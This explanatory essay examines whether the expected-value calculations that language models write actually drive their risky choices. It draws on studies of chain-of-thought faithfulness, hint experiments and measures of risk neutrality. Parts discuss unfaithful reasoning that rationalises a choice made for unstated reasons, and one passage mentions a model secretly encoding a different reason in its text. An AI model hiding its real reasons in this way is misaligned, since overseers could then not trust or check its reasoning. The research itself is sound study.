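# Expected-value calculations in language-model reasoning: whether they drive the decision or accompany it

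## Expected-value calculations and the choices they are written to support

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. When asked to choose between uncertain options, large language models often write out an expected-value calculation and then state a choice. It is an open question whether the calculation produces the choice or only accompanies one the model reached some other way, and reading the text does not settle it.

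Take a choice between a sure 9 tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, with nothing otherwise. The tokens are points in a game. A model might write:

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, and 10 is more than 9, so I choose the gamble.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered a range of language models a choice between the gamble and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The EV margin is the difference between the two options' expected values. It favours the gamble by one token when the sure amount is 9, and the sure amount by one token when it is 11. At 10, the expected values are equal.

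For a gamble A with any number of outcomes, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, give the general formula:

EV(A) = Σ pᵢ × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the payoff of outcome i, pᵢ is its probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A chooser who ranks options only by expected value is risk-neutral.

### Four steps from the numbers to the choice

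In an expected-value calculation, a model sets the inputs, does the arithmetic, compares the results and makes a choice. Each step can fail separately, and each failure has different implications for whether the calculation drives the decision or only accompanies it.

The inputs are the probabilities and payoffs. In the token gamble, the prompt supplies them all, though the model can still miscopy one or leave out the losing branch. Leaving out that branch doesn't change the expected value if its payoff is zero, but overstates it if the payoff is a loss. In most practical decisions, the model has to supply the probability itself. A prompt in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) contains a worked case in which the chooser can pay a fixed cost of 50 or risk losing 300 if some event occurs. At a probability of 0.20, taking the risk has an expected value of −60, so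 paying 50 is better. At 0.15, the expected value would be −45 and paying would be worse. Paying is better only if the estimated probability is above one in six, and the text may not show where that estimate came from. A model that already favoured paying could write down a probability above one in six, and the rest of the calculation would still be correct.

Arithmetic is the easiest step for a reader to check, and mistakes in it seem to explain few of current models' departures from expected value. Zhu and colleagues suggest that computational errors may explain much of people's departure from expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues looked at 13,538 replies in which a language model chose the option with the lower expected value, in a token gamble with money attached and in realistic scenarios. Two other language models sorted the replies by cause. Miscalculation accounted for at most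 5% of any model's departures, except in Zhipu AI's GLM family, where it reached 11%.

In some replies that looked like miscalculations, the model had calculated a different quantity. For one investment, GPT-5.6 calculated the value of the fund after ten years of compounding, 0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.16, where the researchers had expected the average yearly return of 7%. They found 82 replies that used compounded wealth, geometric means or expected log utility in place of the plain expected value. In 53 of them, the model still chose the option with the higher expected value.

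A model can also write a wrong number that does not affect its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of case from mathematics in which a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later uses 13 to add up the perimeter without mentioning the change. The counterpart in the token gamble would be a model that writes 0.5 × 20 = 8 and takes the gamble anyway. Since 8 is less than 9, the choice cannot have followed from the number it wrote. The mathematical cases do not show how often this happens with gambles, but they show that a correct final answer does not guarantee that the model used the working above it.

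When a model compares expected values, the most common error is probably mishandling the minus sign. An expected value of −50 is better than one of −60, but a model that compares only the sizes of the numbers will pick −60. A model can also compare the wrong pair of numbers, such as the 20 tokens it might win and the 9 it could have for certain, when it should compare the gamble's expected value with the 9. If the expected values are equal, the model's choice must depend on something else.

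The model then has to state a choice, which need not be the one that the comparison favours. It may give weight to a consideration outside the sum, or respond to a trivial feature such as the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had four small models explain their reasoning before making economic choices, and estimated how strongly an option's position affected the choice. Written reasoning did not remove the effect. The estimate rose from 0.17 without reasoning to 2.63 with it for Llama 3.1 (8B), and went from 0.31 to −1.14 for Qwen 3 (8B), a stronger effect in the opposite direction. They suggest that the reasoning may be rationalising the bias. Larger models look steadier, at least on simple gambles. When Mikaelson and colleagues swapped the order of the sure amount and the gamble, the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol,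 Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not change, though that of Claude Opus 5 moved by almost a full token.

### When refusing the gamble is not a mistake

A model that writes "10 is more than 9" and then takes the 9 tokens has not necessarily contradicted itself. The comparison ranks the options by the average number of tokens they yield, and the choice may depend on something other than that average.

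In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738; English translation 1954), the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli discussed in effect the same gamble with every amount multiplied by a thousand. A very poor man holds a lottery ticket that will pay either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The probabilities and prizes are the same for both men, but they differ in how much a further ducat is worth to them, which Bernoulli called its utility.

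His remedy was to keep the form of the sum and change what goes into it. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the modern formula:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the chooser takes option A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Ranking options by expected utility gives the same order as ranking them by expected value if utility rises in proportion to the number of tokens, but the two rankings can differ if each additional token adds less utility than the one before.

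How far they disagree depends on the utilities. Bernoulli proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what the chooser already has, which makes utility a logarithm of total holdings. For a chooser who starts with w tokens, the sure option has utility log(w + 9) and the gamble has expected utility ½ log(w + 20) + ½ log(w). The gamble is better when w(w + 20) > (w + 9)², which simplifies to 20w > 18w + 81, or w > 40.5. So under Bernoulli's rule, a chooser with 40 tokens or fewer should take the sure 9, and one with 41 or more should gamble.

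The same rule yields a certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which the chooser is indifferent between taking it and taking the gamble. For someone who starts with w tokens, the certainty equivalent of this gamble is √(w(w + 20)) − w. Someone who starts with 10 tokens should accept any sure amount above about 7.3 instead of the gamble, while someone who starts with 100 should hold out for about 9.5. As holdings grow, the certainty equivalent approaches 10, the risk-neutral answer. Bernoulli noted that the ordinary expected-value rule remains approximately right when the stakes are insignificant, so this defence does not justify a well-supplied chooser in turning down a small gamble with a clear advantage.

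Experimenters run the inference in the other direction by varying the sure amount and treating the point at which the model switches as its certainty equivalent. Mikaelson and colleagues put this at 7.98 tokens when Claude Opus 5 chose on behalf of a human, so in that role the model would usually take a sure 9. A figure below 10 counts as risk aversion, but as they point out, a person may prefer a small certain sum because she dislikes risk or because she has no use for a large one, and their method does not separate the two. The prompt also does not state how many tokens the model already holds, so there is no w to put into Bernoulli's formula.

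Diminishing utility may not be the only good reason for caution. A second entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) series, on rival theories, lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. On some views, a chooser could value every token equally and still reasonably prefer the certain 9.

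The written calculation still does not explain the refusal. A model that writes only the comparison of 10 with 9 and then takes the 9 may be choosing sensibly, but its text omits the consideration that decided the choice.

### How written text feeds back into the model

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. The written calculation is the part that states the probabilities, the payoffs, their products and the comparison. This text may or may not affect the choice.

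A language model produces text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. Engineers also call these pieces tokens, so we will call them "text tokens" to distinguish them from the tokens in the gamble. The network passes all the text so far through a series of layers, which compute large arrays of numbers called activations. It uses the activations to compute a probability for every possible next text token. The software draws one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Because the draw is usually random, the same prompt can lead to different choices, so Mikaelson and colleagues presented each sure amount 50 times.

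A model can choose without writing any calculation. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of how models play a simple game of matching pennies, explains that a model with its reasoning switched off answers with a single text token. Any weighing of the options then happens in the activations. With reasoning switched on, the model writes many text tokens before its answer. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought in this way.

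Once the model has written "0.5 × 20 = 10", the 10 becomes part of its input, so the model can read it back and compare it with 9 when naming an option. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes the written text as a kind of external memory for intermediate results. If the model does use the text that way, changing the number could change its choice.

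But the prompt is also part of the input. The 50%, the 20 and the 9 are still there when the model names its option, and the network can compute the answer from them again, or respond to some other feature of the prompt, without using the 10. The survey reports that models often run several lines of computation in parallel while they write, including shortcuts that do not follow the written steps. In addition, every text token gives the model another pass through all its layers, and according to the survey this extra computation can help regardless of what the tokens mean. A model might therefore choose better after writing out a calculation without having used the numbers in it.

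Experiments on other kinds of task suggest that written reasoning sometimes drives a model's answer and sometimes only accompanies it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school-level mathematics and in 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. None of these problems were gambles, so the figures apply to gambles only by analogy. If the pattern does hold for gambles, the token example belongs nearer the low figure, because halving 20 is very easy.

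### Two versions of the question

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chain of thought as computation from chain of thought as rationalisation. In the token gamble, the chain of thought is computation if the model works out that the gamble is worth 10, compares that with 9, and chooses the gamble because of the comparison. It is rationalisation if something else has already settled the choice, perhaps a habit of picking the second option or a quick estimate that the model never writes down, and the model writes a calculation that agrees with it. Because the text can be identical in both cases, a usable definition of "driving" a choice has to refer to what would happen if the calculation were different.

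Checking a model's probabilities and payoffs before acting on its choice tests the basis for that choice only if the calculation produced it. If it did not, correcting a wrong number may leave the choice unchanged, and the reader has what Barez and colleagues call misplaced trust. They see this danger in medicine, law and autonomous vehicles, whose engineers may repair the wrong fault.

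## What it means for a written calculation to drive a choice

Researchers draw a causal diagram to state what would happen if a written calculation were different. An arrow in the diagram means that changing one thing can change another. The diagram for the token gamble needs four parts. Q is the question, which offers a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure 9. H is the network's internal state after reading the question, meaning its activations over the prompt, which stay the same whatever the model writes afterwards. C is the written calculation, and A is the choice.

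Q → H → C → A, with another arrow from H straight to A

The diagram includes a direct arrow from H to A because the network can still use the prompt when it names an option. If that arrow had no influence, the question could affect the choice only through the written text. The calculation would be a by-product of the state that determined the choice if C had no influence on A.

Which arrows matter can vary between tasks, even within arithmetic. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a simpler diagram of instruction, written reasoning and answer, and sorted models' behaviour into four types. In a causal chain, the answer depends on the reasoning but not directly on the instruction's wording. With a common cause, the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning does not affect the answer. In full connection,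 both the instruction and the reasoning affect the answer directly, and in isolation neither does. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, fitted the causal chain on school-level word problems, the common cause on long additions and full connection on multiplication. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies the same four types to reasoning models and describes the text in the common-cause case as an explanation of the model's hidden belief. An expected-value calculation mixes multiplication, addition and comparison, so we can't assume that any of these results applies to it.

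### The effect through the text and the direct effect

The effect through the text is a difference between two probabilities:

P(A | Q, do(C = c′)) − P(A | Q, do(C = c))

Here c is the calculation the model wrote, c′ is a different calculation, and A is a particular choice, such as taking the gamble. The word "do" means that an experimenter puts the calculation into the text and lets the model continue from there. The experimenter changes only the calculation and keeps the question the same. Comparing replies to different questions would not show whether the calculation affects the choice. A smaller prize leads to both a smaller written number and fewer gambles, so the number and the choice would vary together even if the model never used the number.

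In the token gamble, c could be "0.5 × 20 = 10, and 10 is more than 9", and c′ could be "0.5 × 20 = 8, and 8 is less than 9". Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gambles 95 times in 100 after c and 25 times in 100 after c′. The effect through the text is then 0.25 − 0.95 = −0.70. An effect near zero would mean that the model gambles about as often after either calculation.

For the direct effect, the question changes and the calculation stays:

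P(A | Q′, do(C = c)) − P(A | Q, do(C = c))

An experimenter might raise the sure amount in the prompt from 9 to 11 but keep the written calculation, which compares the gamble's expected value of 10 with 9. A model that relied only on the calculation would still choose the gamble, while one that used the new amount in the prompt would take the 11. Taking the 11 is hardly a fault, since the calculation is now out of date. A more revealing test changes the prompt but leaves the calculation correct, for example by swapping the order of the options or adding a remark that an expert would take the sure amount. If the model then switches from the gamble to the 9, something other than the calculation caused the switch.

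Bao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on arithmetic, holding GPT-3.5's own written steps fixed and adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested a wrong answer. The model's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 22.8% on long additions but hardly changed on word problems.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both effects by adding a hint to the prompt that favoured one answer. They had the model write its reasoning with and without the hint. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the reasoning written without it. To measure the effect through the text, they left the hint out but pasted in the reasoning written with it. This has a practical advantage over inventing c′, because the model wrote the pasted text itself. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) separates the two effects in the same way, and takes a large direct effect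 to mean that a model relies more on the problem than on its written steps.

### Influence, necessity and completeness

The claim that a model "uses" its written calculation could mean several things. The calculation has influence if changing it changes the choice. It is necessary if the model would choose differently, or worse, without it. It is complete if no unwritten factor affects the choice.

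The effect through the text measures influence, which Barez and colleagues call causal relevance. They test for it by replacing a statement with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, they count the statement as irrelevant.

A calculation can influence a choice without being necessary for it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models yes-or-no questions on four kinds of task and changed their written reasoning in two ways. Replacing it with three dots changed the answer at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed the answer more often. When the question was whether a sentence contained an anachronism, misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers, though reasoning did little for accuracy on that task. These questions weren't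 gambles, but a model could easily behave the same way when a gamble is simple, following a misleading calculation even though it didn't need one to choose.

Necessity can also apply to single steps. In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with a chain of steps that led to a correct answer. They score each step by its probability of necessity, which is the probability that the answer would have been wrong if someone had corrupted that step and the model had rewritten the later steps. They then cut the low-scoring steps. On a set of school-level word problems, one version of the method shortened the average reasoning from about 114 words to 27, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Much of what a model writes may therefore be unnecessary even when some of it matters.

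Their definition needs adjusting for gambles, which may have no single correct answer. One can instead ask whether the model would have made the same choice without the calculation. Asking whether it would have chosen worse requires a standard, such as how closely its choices follow expected value over many gambles. A model might take the gamble over a sure 9 with or without a calculation, but still need the calculation for gambles with six outcomes.

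Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish. One direct effect from a factor that the text leaves out refutes it, but confirming it requires ruling out every such factor. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tries to measure completeness by finding features, recognisable patterns in the model's activations, that are involved both in writing the reasoning and in predicting the answer. It then compares the effect of intervening on these shared features with that of intervening on all the features involved in the prediction. On average, the shared features accounted for 88% of the effect. This is encouraging, but a feature can be active while the model writes even if a reader cannot find it in the text, and the proportion could be quite different for gambles.

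### Faithful, correct and plausible

A written calculation is faithful if it reports how the model made the choice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

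Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. A model might have to choose between a sure 9 and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20. If it writes "10 is more than 9, so I choose the gamble" but chose the gamble because it came second, its reasoning is correct and plausible but unfaithful. If it writes "0.5 × 20 = 8" and takes the 9 because 9 is more than 8, its reasoning is faithful despite the arithmetic error.

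Barez and colleagues, however, call reasoning faithful only if it also follows correct procedure, so they would not count the mistaken calculation as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's usage, which lacks this requirement, is more useful for finding errors, because engineers most need an accurate account of wrong decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. People should not judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because that measures plausibility. Researchers also should not score explanations against correct answers, because that tests what the model should have done rather than what it did. Even a useful explanation may be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, though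 the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decides.

They also think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs. That seems the right approach for expected-value calculations, since the same model may rely on its written calculation in a complicated gamble and ignore it in a simple one.

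### Where the definitions come apart

Suppose a model usually declines the token gamble, but usually accepts it if the prompt includes a remark that an expert would gamble or if a written calculation favours gambling. It gambles 10% of the time with neither the remark nor the calculation, and 90% of the time with either or both. When both are present, the choice is overdetermined. Deleting only one leaves the rate at 90%, so an experimenter who tried each deletion separately would conclude that neither had any effect. Adding either one to the bare prompt raises the rate by 80 percentage points, so the two separate effects sum to 160 points, twice the effect of adding both.

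*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) shows that experiments that change one thing and watch the output systematically miss causes when each is enough on its own to produce that output. The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory of causation underlies the method, had already noted that an effect can have a cause even if it would have happened without that cause. Mueller writes about components inside a network, but the reasoning applies equally to written text.

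A model may have relied on a written step even if deleting that step leaves its answer unchanged, although people often infer otherwise. Barez and colleagues report that a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after experimenters deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", and they conclude that the model was not relying on that step. But they also describe evidence that models have redundant routes to an answer, and that another route can take over when an experimenter blocks one. If so, the model may have relied on the step until it was deleted. Testing this would require disabling both routes or choosing a question on which they lead to different answers.

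A calculation can also serve as a check on a choice the model already favours. Suppose the model leans towards the gamble before it writes anything, calculates that the gamble is worth 10, more than the 9 it could take instead, and gambles. The choice might have been predictable from the model's activations, and deleting the calculation would not change it. But if the calculation had come to 8, the model would have taken the 9. In their results, Cox and colleagues also distinguish whether a model has formed an answer before it writes from whether later text can override that answer.

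A calculation like that drives the choice in the sense that matters to someone auditing the numbers, because a wrong number would have led to a different choice. This holds only if the calculation could have favoured a different option, which is doubtful when the model has to estimate a probability and its early leaning may bias the estimate.

Suppose a model gambles only when the gamble's expected value exceeds the sure amount by at least two tokens, but never mentions this margin. Mikaelson and colleagues measured about this much caution in Claude Opus 5 when it chose for a human. If the gamble's expected value is 10 and the sure amount is 7, the model writes "10 is more than 7" and gambles. If the sure amount is 9, it writes "10 is more than 9" and takes the 9. The calculation is correct and influences the choice in both cases, since changing the 10 to a 14 would lead the model to gamble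 over a sure 9 as well. It is also incomplete in both cases because it leaves out the margin, but this is hard to notice when the sure amount is 7, since the choice matches the calculation.

Even on a lenient reading of completeness, the text fails as a guide to the model's other choices. Barez and colleagues don't require the text to match every internal operation, as long as it gives enough insight into the model's reasoning. But a reader who saw only "10 is more than 7, so I choose the gamble" would wrongly expect the model to choose the gamble over a sure 9. The sum in the text did still help produce the model's original choice.

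A model can also ignore a supplied calculation and redo it internally. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist compares this to an experiment in which a machine takes over a person's voice. The machine makes her say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian, then releases her just before she names the language of Paris. If she says "French", she contradicts the machine's words, and the experimenter records her as unfaithful. A model that finds the incorrect calculation "0.5 × 20 = 8" in its text and gambles anyway may likewise be labelled unfaithful because it relied on its own calculation.

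The effect through the text is then close to zero, so the calculation does not drive the choice. But the calculation the model would have written itself, with 10 in it, might still be an accurate report of its reasoning. nostalgebraist describes this as a case where the same reasoning separately produces the text and the answer, which is most likely when the question is easy.

A written calculation can also influence a choice without accurately reporting how the model made it. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, a model's text openly gives one reason for an answer while secretly encoding a different one. Changing the text could change the answer, but a reader would still have the wrong reason for it. In a less exotic case, a model might respond to the confident tone of a calculation but not to its numbers. Evidence that a calculation drives a choice is therefore not automatically evidence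 that it reports how the choice was made, or vice versa.

### The argument that written reasoning is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, meaning an understanding of the model's decisions that people can safely act on. By "not necessary" they mean that people could understand the choice without the text, whereas necessity as defined above concerns whether the model could make the choice without it.

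1. People can rely on written reasoning as an explanation only if it is procedurally sound, causally relevant to the answer, and complete.
2. The reasoning that current models write often fails one of these conditions. Reordering the options in multiple-choice prompts, for example, cut accuracy by as much as 36% in one set of experiments, and the models' explanations never mentioned the order.
3. The failures are to be expected from the way networks compute. Many processes run in parallel, while the text is a single sequence of steps that can describe at most one of them.
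4. Readers cannot identify the failures from the text. A coherent explanation may be invented, and a flawed one may reflect what the model did.
5. Written reasoning is therefore not enough for interpretability unless something else confirms it.

The claim that the written reasoning is not necessary for explaining a decision has less support. It would be true if researchers could explain decisions by examining activations directly, and Barez and colleagues recommend developing methods for this. But they concede that current tools require substantial resources, may not work well on larger models, and produce results that even experts can find hard to interpret. For now, explaining a decision without the text may be possible in principle but impractical in most cases.

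The fourth premise is the most secure, as the token gamble illustrated. The third is more doubtful because much of the evidence for parallel routes comes from small models, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. Under their lenient reading of completeness, the premise is also less damaging than it looks, because a text could omit several parallel processes and still describe the one a reader needs to know about.

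They also accept that on difficult problems the written steps may be part of the computation, and that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. The argument is therefore a good reason to test a written expected-value calculation before relying on it, but it doesn't show that such calculations play no part in the choice.

### Text that informs without being complete

Zaman and Srivastava reply that much of the evidence for unfaithful reasoning comes from experiments with hints. These experiments count a model's written reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the reasoning does not mention it. In their view, this confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, because any short account of a large computation has to leave things out.

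The researchers first reproduced the usual result. When a prompt claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or conveyed the answer less obviously, at least 80% of the reasoning texts that accompanied a switch to that answer did not mention the hint. They then pasted the texts that did not mention the professor into prompts without the hint. These texts still changed the probability of the professor's answer in all three small models, on all three sets of general-knowledge and reasoning questions. The hint had therefore worked partly through the text, even though the text never mentioned it.

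That is evidence that the reasoning influences the choice, but not that it reveals everything else that did. Suppose a remark about a professor leads a model to dwell on the danger of ending up with nothing, and the model then takes the sure 9. The text would have helped produce the choice, but a reader would still not know that the remark about the professor had contributed.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a model given several attempts was more likely to mention the professor at least once. With 16 attempts, one of Google's small models did so close to 90% of the time, though the other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference with the less obvious hints. This supports their claim that some omissions are a matter of selection, but someone relying on a model's advice usually sees only one attempt. The language model that judged whether a text mentioned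 the hint detected only 31% of the mentions, so some texts counted as omitting the hint may have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings did not change.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (METR, 2025) offers a more practical defence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad and asking whether it contains enough information to detect the behaviour of interest. Its researchers gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were simple, and others were so complicated that the models could not use them without writing out the steps. In 21,272 replies that used the complicated clues, the researchers found only three in which a model may have both hidden its steps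 and failed to mention the clue. The models often did not acknowledge using simple clues, but another language model could nearly always detect this use from the text.

METR's results concern mathematics problems and models from 2025, and how far they apply to gambles depends on how hard the calculation is. A model may be unable to evaluate a gamble with many outcomes and awkward probabilities without writing, in which case its working should appear in the text. But it can halve 20 without writing anything. It also doesn't need to write anything to apply a preference for safe options, so METR's findings give little reason to expect that an unwritten aversion to risk would show up in the calculation.

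## Choosing as if by expected value

The simplest evidence about how a model decides is the choices it makes. But a model can look as though it is calculating expected value, gambling exactly when the gamble has the higher expected value, while following a different rule. Suppose it takes the sure amount whenever that is at least half the prize, and gambles otherwise. In the token gamble, it would gamble rather than take a sure 9, but it would take a sure 11. A risk-neutral chooser would do the same, but this model would not have used a probability. The shortcut can go wrong only when the chance of winning is not 50%. For example, a 30% chance of 20 tokens has an expected value of 6, but the model would still choose it over a sure 9.

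Decision theorists have a formal version of this point. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility:

- Completeness: the chooser can rank any two options, if only as equals.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
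- Independence: mixing the same third option into both A and B does not reverse the preference between them.

The theorem concerns only the pattern of choices, so it holds however the chooser arrives at them. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on these conditions and found that models met them more often when they wrote out their thinking before answering. Calculating expected values would produce this improvement, but so would following any other consistent ranking.

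### How closely choices track expected value

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine models choices between a 50:50 gamble and a sure option, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano followed expected value closely. Each gambled on at least 94% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value and on at most 10% when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (84% and 11%) and Llama 3.1 70B (73% and 21%) were less consistent. GPT-4o mini gambled on 54% of trials when the gamble had the lower expected value. Llama 4 Maverick seldom gambled, and expected value made little difference to how often it did (32% and 23%).

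When the two expected values were equal, every model except GPT-4o mini preferred the sure option, gambling on only 11% to 38% of these trials. Something other than expected value must have broken these ties. Tak and colleagues found a similar preference in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. When they set the expected values of two gambles to match, the model strongly favoured the one with known 50:50 odds over the one with unknown odds.

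Marks and Vollberg also tested whether the choices could come from an emotional valuation that the models did not write out. They asked the models to rate how each gain or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When rating outcomes one at a time, the models often gave small sums nearly the maximum rating, and most rated gains as more intense than equal losses. The ratings did not reliably predict the choices any better than the sums of money did. This makes a hidden emotional valuation, at least of the kind the models report, a less likely explanation, but many other shortcuts remain possible.

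Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with an imaginary chooser that always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. The models fell into two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the chooser's at between 0.86 and 1. For leading conversational models, which reply without a long chain of thought, the correlation was below 0.5. Changing the order of the options, or presenting gains as losses, strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models.

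These results rest on only three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. With so few pairs, a model can match expected value while using a different rule. Ge and colleagues fitted a more flexible rule to each model's choices, in which a probability p of winning x has the value

w(p) × x^σ, where w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter σ sets the curvature applied to payoffs, and γ sets the distortion applied to probabilities. When both equal 1, the rule reduces to expected value. For GPT-5.1, the best fit was σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, and the fitted rule reproduced the model's choices almost perfectly. The table shows the values this rule gives for the three pairs and the token gamble, each expressed as an equivalent sure amount.

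| Option A | Option B | Expected values (A, B) | Sure amounts under the fitted rule (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33, 32.64 | 29.9, 29.5 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000, 3,500 | 3,520, 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.74, 0.77 |
| 50% chance of 20 | 9 for certain | 10, 9 | 8.7, 9 |

Both rules lead to the same choice in all three pairs from the experiment, but they differ on the token gamble, where a chooser using the fitted rule would take the sure 9. GPT-5.1 probably does not use the fitted rule, since Mikaelson and colleagues found that it usually prefers the gamble to a sure 9. But it took a different experiment to show this, and Ge and colleagues themselves warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact parameters.

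Replacing the stated odds with a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs gave better evidence. A history might contain fifteen payoffs of $100 and five of nothing, so calculating the expected value required averaging them. All the leading models moved away from expected value when the odds were replaced with histories. The leading reasoning models moved moderately, while the conversational models and most of the smaller, openly available reasoning models moved sharply. Even so, the best-fitting σ and γ for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were now between 0.98 and 1.01, almost exactly the values for expected value. The histories varied more than the three stated pairs, so another rule would have been less likely to match expected value by chance.

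Many models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20. This would be surprising if arithmetic were the main obstacle, since 100 numbers are more work to average. However, longer histories also reflect the true odds more accurately, which could explain some of the improvement.

### Why a switching point of 9.5 counts as neutral

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models' choices in the token gamble stay the same when unimportant details change. They used fifteen OpenAI models in three sizes, from five generations between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6. They varied the answer format, the order of the options, whether all eleven sure amounts (5 to 15 tokens) appeared together, and whether the model explained its thinking before choosing.

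To estimate the certainty equivalent, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the proportion of times the model took each sure amount x:

P(sure amount) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The estimate is x = −a/b, the point where the curve crosses 50%. Among the full-size models, the estimate rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models' estimates changed less steadily, with the smallest size falling from 8.97 at GPT-4 to 7.06 at GPT-5.4 before recovering. By GPT-5.6, the estimates for all three sizes were within half a token of the value Mikaelson and colleagues count as perfect neutrality.

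Marks and Vollberg put perfect risk neutrality at about 9.5 tokens, although the gamble is worth 10, because they offered only whole numbers of tokens. A risk-neutral model gambles rather than take a sure 9, takes a sure 11, and can choose either option at 10. If it always takes the sure 10, the fitted curve crosses 50% halfway between 9 and 10. If it always gambles at 10, the curve crosses at 10.5. A result of 9.5 therefore means that the model follows expected value and takes the sure amount when the two options are equal, as most of the models they tested did.

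A slightly risk-averse model that gambled only when the gamble's expected value was at least half a token higher would also choose the gamble over 9 tokens but take 10 tokens over the gamble. In a related experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues report several estimates of 9.50 with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98, which covers nearly the whole gap between 9 and 10. Their experiment can rule out a large unwritten safety margin, but not one smaller than a token.

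### With and without written reasoning

The early OpenAI models were closer to neutral when they explained their thinking before answering than when they only gave an answer. This is more direct evidence than a match with expected value, because the model and the gamble stayed the same and only the written reasoning was added. Writing out the reasoning therefore changed the choices, but the numbers in it may not have been the cause. The extra text also let the models do more computation before answering, and the instruction to explain may have prompted them to treat the question as arithmetic.

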